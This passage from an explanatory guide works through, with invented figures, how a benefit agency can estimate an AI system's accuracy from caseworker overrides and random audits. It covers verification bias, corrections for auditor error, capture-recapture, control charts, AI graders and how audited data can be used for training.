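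## A worked example: estimating accuracy from 10,000 logged reviews

Suppose Peter Lund's benefit agency has run its review gate for one quarter. The AI system made 10,000 recommendations to pay or refuse a claim, and caseworkers reviewed all of them and logged 300 overrides. The system's accuracy is probably about 93%, which the agency can find out by re-examining 700 of the claims. A manager who looked only at the 3% override rate might report 97%. All these numbers are invented.

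The agency should first check that the log is complete. Linked hashes reveal an altered entry but not one that the software never wrote, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. If the decision service numbers every decision it releases, staff can check that each number has a review, as all 10,000 do in this example.

### Re-examining 700 claims

The agency randomly selects 100 of the 300 overrides and 600 of the 9,700 accepted outputs. Senior caseworkers, acting as auditors, decide each of these claims again from the original evidence. In this blind second review, the auditor sees neither the AI output nor the first caseworker's decision, and the software compares the answers afterwards. Overrides and accepted outputs should be mixed in one queue, because an auditor who knows a batch contains only overrides will expect the AI system to be wrong.

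*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own human labels lacked this protection, since the form showed labelers an AI grader's verdict.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the log | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Outputs audited | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| AI wrong among those audited | 80 (80%) | 30 (5%) | |
| Estimated AI errors in the log | 240 | 485 | 725 |

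The last row applies each group's error rate to the whole group. Two-thirds of the estimated errors are in outputs that caseworkers accepted.

As a formula, with W for a group's share of all outputs and p for the error rate among its audited outputs:

Error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = (0.03 × 0.80) + (0.97 × 0.05) = 7.25%

Accuracy is therefore about 92.8%. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples, also depends on the number of audits in each group, n:

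Standard error = √[W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 0.87 percentage points

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives an error rate of roughly 5.5% to 9.0%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more exact formula that accounts for the audited outputs being part of the batch, which narrows the interval to 5.6% to 8.9%.

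Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the accepted outputs, because they make up 97% of the log. If the agency had audited all 300 overrides and only 400 accepted outputs, the margin would have been 2.1 points instead of 1.7. Choi and colleagues found a larger effect in simulated audits of an AI model's exam answers, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 audits, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of audits and 2.5 when larger groups got more.

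*Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends that organisations document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. An agency that sets its target after seeing the results can always choose one that the system meets. Suppose the agency's plan had set a target of 95% accuracy. Judged by the override rate, the system would pass comfortably, but the audits put its accuracy between 91.0% and 94.5%, so it missed the target.

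The ICO doesn't prescribe a sample size, which is reasonable because the right size depends on how much precision the agency needs and how much time it has for audits. If each audit takes 45 minutes, 700 audits take 525 hours. Reducing the margin of error from 1.7 percentage points to 1 would require about 1,800 audits of accepted outputs instead of 600.

### Verification bias

The agency audited a third of the overrides but only 6% of the accepted outputs, so it can't just add up the results. Other ways of using the same records give quite different figures:

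| Method | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Treat every override as an AI error and every acceptance as correct | 97.0% |
| Audit the overrides and assume that every accepted output is right | 97.6% |
| Add up all 700 audits without weighting them | 84.3% |
| Weight each group by its size | 92.8% |

Verification bias is the error that results from checking only a non-random subset of outputs against a reference answer. The second method is badly biased because the agency checks only outputs that a caseworker doubted. The third is biased in the opposite direction because doubtful outputs make up 14% of the audits but only 3% of the log.

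Medical researchers have the same problem when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the definitive one. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, explains that leaving out the unverified patients makes a test look better at finding disease than it is. In the agency, the caseworker's override is like a positive test for an AI error. The auditors found 110 wrong outputs, of which caseworkers had overridden 80, so it might seem that caseworkers catch 73% of errors. After weighting, the catch rate is:

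240 / 725 = 33%

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the standard medical correction, devised by the statisticians Begg and Greenes. It assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the disease is as common in unverified patients as in verified ones. The agency's weighting works the same way. Because the agency picked its audits at random within each group, the audited claims should resemble the others in that group. Appeals couldn't provide this assurance, since claimants choose whether to appeal. Unlike Allegheny County, the agency can still check the cases where nobody intervened, because every accepted claim's file contains the bank statements.

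Weighting works poorly when the audits find very few missed errors, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns. Suppose the agency had audited only 40 accepted outputs and found two errors. The estimate would still be 485, but each error would represent about 243 claims, and finding one more would have raised the estimate by half. Even with 600 audits, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 43%.

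### What the caseworkers corrected and what they added

Caseworkers overrode 240 wrong recommendations and 60 correct ones. Because each decision is either to pay or to refuse, overriding a wrong recommendation makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong:

Wrong final decisions = 485 missed errors + 60 mistaken overrides = 545

Review therefore reduced the number of wrong decisions from 725 to 545, or by about a quarter. If each review took five minutes, the agency spent about 833 hours to avoid 180 wrong decisions, or 4.6 hours for each. That may be well worth it if a wrong decision means a family loses its home, but the agency could probably do better by helping caseworkers catch more errors in the same time.

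The calculation is more complicated when the AI system recommends an amount. A caseworker may correctly reject a payment of $400 but replace it with $450 when the right amount is $500. The auditors would then need to score the final decision separately from the AI output.

Planted cases provide a check on the 725. During the quarter, the agency put 60 wrong recommendations for invented claimants into the queue, in the way the previous section described, and caseworkers caught 21 of them. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 240 they caught are 35% of the total:

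240 / 0.35 = 686 errors

The two estimates are close, but their agreement is only moderate support because both depend on the same figure of 240, and with only 60 planted cases, the total number of errors could be between about 500 and 1,000. A large disagreement would be more informative. If caseworkers had caught 48 of the 60, the implied total would be only 300, and the agency should suspect that its planted errors were too easy or that its auditors were calling correct outputs wrong.

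### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

Auditors are people too, and they can miss an error or wrongly report one. A formula named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, corrects for both. It needs the auditors' sensitivity, which here is the share of AI errors that they identify, and their specificity, the share of correct outputs that they confirm as correct. The outputs that auditors call wrong consist of real errors they identified and correct outputs they misjudged:

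Reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the agency tests its auditors on claims with known answers and finds a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. For the accepted outputs, the corrected error rate is:

(0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 4.5%

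For the overrides it is 88.8%. The two groups together then contain about 702 errors instead of 725, so in this case the auditors' two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The result can change a great deal with slightly different auditors:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 725 |
| 90% | 99% | 702 |
| 80% | 100% | 906 |
| 90% | 97% | 489 |
| 90% | 95% | 265 |

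In the last row, the auditors wrongly report 5% of correct outputs, which would explain every error they reported among the accepted ones. When errors are rare, specificity matters most, and measuring it well takes many test claims. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to an AI model that judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The model correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 97%, but with so few pairs the true value could be from about 91% to 99%. A range that wide would make the correction useless for this agency, which would need several hundred test claims known to be correct.

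The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also can't recover missed errors when a checker reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI conversations in which an automatic checker found no faults, so the correction recovered none of the 23 that people had confirmed.

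The formula also assumes that auditors are equally good on every claim. A caseworker has already missed the errors among accepted outputs, so they are probably harder for an auditor to find. If auditors identify only 60% of them and make no false reports, the accepted outputs contain about 808 errors, not 485. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The automated reviewer may have been too strict, but a gap that large is a good reason to test auditors before trusting their totals.

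### Errors that two reviewers both miss

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain, even without a reference answer, by using capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces the method to Petersen's work on migrating fish in 1896 and Lincoln's on waterfowl in 1930. Software engineers have used it since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed.

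Suppose two caseworkers separately check the same random 1,000 AI outputs, and each finds 24 errors. Eight errors are on both lists. The second caseworker has therefore found eight of the first one's 24, which suggests that she finds a third of all errors. If her own 24 are a third of the total, there are 72:

24 × 24 / 8 = 72

The caseworkers found 40 different errors between them, which leaves about 32 that neither found. A version of the estimate by the statistician Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which reduces bias in small samples. It gives a total of 68 errors.

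The reasoning works only if finding an error tells you nothing about whether the other person will find it. Suppose instead that 36 of the 72 errors are easy to see and that each caseworker finds 24 of those. The other 36 are invisible to both because the review screen cuts off long payment references. The lists would now have about 16 errors in common:

24 × 24 / 16 = 36

The estimate has fallen by half, and it leaves out the errors the agency most needs to know about. The agency couldn't detect the problem from the two lists, because a large overlap between them looks like thorough work.

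Theodoro demonstrated this failure in an experiment that tested whether capture–recapture could recover the true number of actions by AI agents when log entries were missing. Software replayed the agents' recorded actions while two logging components failed together and restarted. The 95% interval based on the two logs alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, not counting another 23 that Theodoro set aside because of technical faults. A similar method succeeded in 269 of the 277 when it also used a third record of a different kind, the final state of the files and accounts that the agents had changed. For the benefit agency, a second caseworker with the same screen is like the second log, and payroll records from employers would be more like the third record.

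Mistaken overrides distort the estimate in the other direction. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where a faulty genetic test creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. If the first caseworker's list has six false errors as well as her 24 real ones, the estimate becomes 30 × 24 / 8 = 90. Auditors should therefore confirm the errors on each list before anyone compares the lists.

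### What zero errors in 300 checks proves

Imagine that the auditors had checked 300 accepted outputs and found nothing wrong. It would be natural to conclude that the accepted outputs are free of errors, but a small error rate could easily produce the same result. If 1% of accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 random checks would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no errors would be less than 1 in 20. The exact limit for k checks with no errors is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or approximately 3/k. In this log, a 1% error rate would mean 97 wrong decisions among the accepted outputs.

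*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the rule in reverse to work out how much checking an organisation must do before it can stop. To show that fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, the organisation needs about 3,000 checks that find no errors. These have to come from the same kind of work, so an error-free record on simple wage claims doesn't justify releasing refusals to self-employed people without review.

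*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers the same rule for drug side effects, advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the auditors find only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The agency must also set the number of checks in advance. If it restarts the count after each error until it gets 300 clean checks in a row, even a fairly poor system will eventually pass.

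### Finding out what changed

An average for the whole quarter can hide a group of claimants whom the system treats badly. Suppose one in five accepted outputs concerns a self-employed claimant:

| Claimant | Accepted outputs | Audited | AI wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 7,760 | 480 | 12 | 2.5% | 194 |
| Self-employed | 1,940 | 120 | 18 | 15% | 291 |

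The self-employed error rate is uncertain, at roughly 9% to 21%, but it is clearly much higher than the rate for employees. Accuracy can differ far more between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested AI models on work for regulated firms, and one model was 93% accurate overall but only 32% accurate at reconciling statements.

The agency should also separate its results by model version. Suppose it installed a new version for the last month of the quarter, and auditors who checked 200 accepted outputs each month found 7, 10 and then 13 errors. The error rate was 4.3% for the old version and 6.5% for the new one, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few audits.

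A control chart helps people avoid reacting to every such change. It plots each month's error rate with limits that ordinary chance variation should rarely cross. The usual limits for a proportion, as in ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a guide from an NHS trust in London, are three standard errors either side of the average. For an average of 5% and 200 audits a month:

5% ± 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 5% ± 4.6 points = 0.4% to 9.6%

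Staff should therefore investigate any month with 20 or more errors. They should also investigate any month with none, because auditors may have stopped looking carefully. The 5% baseline is uncertain after one quarter, so the agency should recalculate the limits once it has data from a longer stable period.

The chart is slow to detect moderate changes. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, each month's rate would have only about an even chance of crossing the upper limit. Extra rules can help, such as investigating after nine consecutive months above the average, but each adds some false alarms. Checking after every audit adds many more. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) found that a common statistical test, repeated after each new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

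A hospital in Eindhoven used AI software to outline organs on scans before radiotherapy, and built control charts from the edits staff made to those outlines (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*). The hospital automatically saved each AI outline and the version a doctor approved. After a software upgrade, the charts showed that staff were changing the outline of the upper arm bone more than before, which matched a decline in quality they had noticed in their daily work. Of 93 unusually large or small edits over six months, 12 were human errors.

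Edits and overrides are cheap to chart because they need no audits, but a change in them may come from the reviewers. Suppose the agency's override rate rises to 5.4% in the next quarter. Two quite different things could have happened:

| | First quarter | AI system got worse | Caseworkers got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 725 | 1,450 | 725 |
| Errors that caseworkers caught | 240 | 480 | 480 |
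| Mistaken overrides | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 3.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Wrong final decisions | 545 | 1,030 | 305 |

The last column could reflect a newly trained group of caseworkers rather than a worse system. The error rate among accepted outputs would help to distinguish these explanations, since it rises when the system gets worse and falls when caseworkers improve. Because it depends on both, the agency should also chart the weighted error rate for all outputs. Planted cases of constant difficulty also measure the caseworkers directly. Yitao Li uses a similar method for AI graders, which repeatedly score a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled, so any change in the scores must come from the grader.

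A change in the mix of claims can also look like a change in the model. If the self-employed share of accepted outputs rose from 20% to 40%, the error rate would rise from 5% to 7.5% even if the system's error rate for each type of claim stayed the same. The agency can remove this effect by applying each type's latest error rate to the original 80:20 mix. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* adjusts hospital results for the year and the season as well as for the patients' condition. But adjustment can account only for recorded differences. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a test of monitoring for AI that reads chest X-rays, adjusts for age and sex and notes that other differences between patients may remain.

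### Using AI graders to stretch the audits

The agency can't afford to have people audit 9,700 accepted outputs, but a second AI model could grade all of them in a few hours. Its grades will contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses the human audits to measure those errors and subtract them.

Suppose the AI grader calls 582 of the 9,700 accepted outputs wrong, or 6.0%. Among the 600 that people also audited, it calls 33 wrong (5.5%), while the auditors found 30 (5.0%). The grader's rate is therefore half a point too high where the agency can check it:

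6.0% − (5.5% − 5.0%) = 5.5%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula and shows that it is unbiased, whatever the grader's error rates. The estimate is higher than the auditors' 5.0% because the grader flagged a slightly larger share of outputs as suspicious in the full log than in the audited sample.

The benefit depends on how closely the grader's answers follow the auditors'. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human audits that would be equally informative:

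Effective sample = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human audits, N is the number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the grader's answers and the auditors'. If the grader identified 24 of the 30 errors and raised nine false alarms, ρ² is 0.56, and the 600 audits are worth about 1,270. The margin for accepted outputs would fall from 1.7 points to 1.2. (The formula is for a refined version of the method, which relies less on weaker graders and would put the estimate at about 5.4%.)

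Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly drawn human labels for each group under comparison, and a ρ² of at least 0.4. A grader with a ρ² below 0.2 isn't worth using. A grader whose instructions were tuned on the 600 audited claims will seem more accurate than it is, so tuning requires a separate set of claims.

The correction is still necessary when AI scores agree closely with human ones. In one of Arawjo's examples, six AI graders scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed "substantially" with human ratings. A standard test on the AI scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

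Recent results suggest that the savings are often small. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, one answering questions and the other grading the answers, with a Rogan–Gladen-type correction. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than an ordinary random audit, even in an idealised comparison that left out some costs. None did on a second set of questions with images. If most answers are right, a grader that approves nearly everything will usually agree with people but find few of the wrong answers. Better graders should save more, but the agency would still have to measure their accuracy on its own claims.

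It would also have to measure the grader's error rates again after each upgrade of the system being graded. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared successive versions of AI coding agents. Correcting a grader's results for a new version using its error rates on the old one raised the typical error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. Fresh human audits avoided this problem, but with 80 audits, using the grader narrowed the interval by only 5%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also advises against applying one system's error rates to another, and recommends auditing a random sample of the current outputs.

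Adding AI graders helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent graders would almost never all be wrong on the same item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the middle score from three language models matched another grader's answer in 73 of the 84 cases where that grader was confidently wrong. If the agency's grader resembles the model that makes the recommendations, it may well miss the same loan repayments.

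### Claims with no clear answer

Disagreement with the AI system doesn't always mean the system made an error. Lund's loan repayment plainly wasn't earnings, but two careful auditors could disagree about whether a claimant and her lodger live together as a couple. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) acknowledges that when the right label is uncertain, some apparent model errors are problems with the labels.

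The agency can measure this by having a second auditor decide some of the same claims blind and sending disagreements to a panel. Suppose the panel finds that 9 of the 30 errors among accepted outputs were arguable and 21 were clear. The clear ones represent about 340 errors in the log, so the total is 580 if the agency leaves out the arguable cases and 725 if it includes them. The agency should publish both figures and send the arguable cases to whoever writes the rules, since two claimants in the same position may be getting different answers.

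### Staff who know they are being measured

Caseworkers who know that managers watch the override rate can change it without improving their decisions. Random audits are harder to manipulate if the software picks the claims and nobody can swap a difficult claim for an easy one. Managers also have an interest in good results, so the auditors shouldn't report to the person whose system they are checking. The ICO asks for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions.

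The log also records caseworkers' work in detail, down to the minute when each one opened a bank statement. It can protect them, for instance by proving that their caseload was impossible, but managers may be tempted to use it to rank them. The audits cover too few cases per caseworker for that. If 20 caseworkers share the 600 audits of accepted outputs equally, each has 30, with an average of 1.5 errors. Even if all 20 were equally good, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them had four or more errors, and a manager might discipline that person for what was only bad luck.

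A serious problem with one reviewer is still possible, and the ICO expects organisations to be able to re-review decisions by a "rogue" reviewer. A caseworker's high error count is a reason to audit more of their decisions, chosen at random, before drawing any conclusion. Caseworkers should know in advance what the log records and what managers may use it for.

### Keeping the evidence and training on it

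The agency's deletion date for bank statements has to leave time for the audits. FAMOS kept some of its monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers couldn't re-analyse one hospital's data because they collected it after that period. The agency can draw its audit sample within days of each decision and keep the bank statements for those 700 claims until the audits and any appeals are over. It can then delete the statements and keep the counts, which are enough to calculate accuracy.

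Developers will also want the log as training data. Shahid and colleagues intend CHAP's structured overrides to support both learning and the evaluation of AI agents. Overrides are useful for learning because they show where the system fails and often why. But if developers treat every final decision in this log as correct, they will train the next model on 545 wrong answers. Most of these are system mistakes that caseworkers accepted, so the new model would learn to repeat them. Van Acht and colleagues similarly advise against using routine edits as a gold standard, because their hospital told staff not to spend much time correcting outlines when the change wouldn't affect treatment.

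Developers may want to train on the 700 audited claims because their answers are more reliable, but a model trained on them could score very well on those claims without being any better at new ones. Before anyone looks at the results, the agency should randomly assign each claimant, with all of their claims, to a training group or a scoring group. Developers can use the training group's overrides and audits freely. They shouldn't see the scoring group's answers, even to study a few mistakes and adjust the model's instructions, until the agency has stopped scoring with those claims and drawn a new sample.
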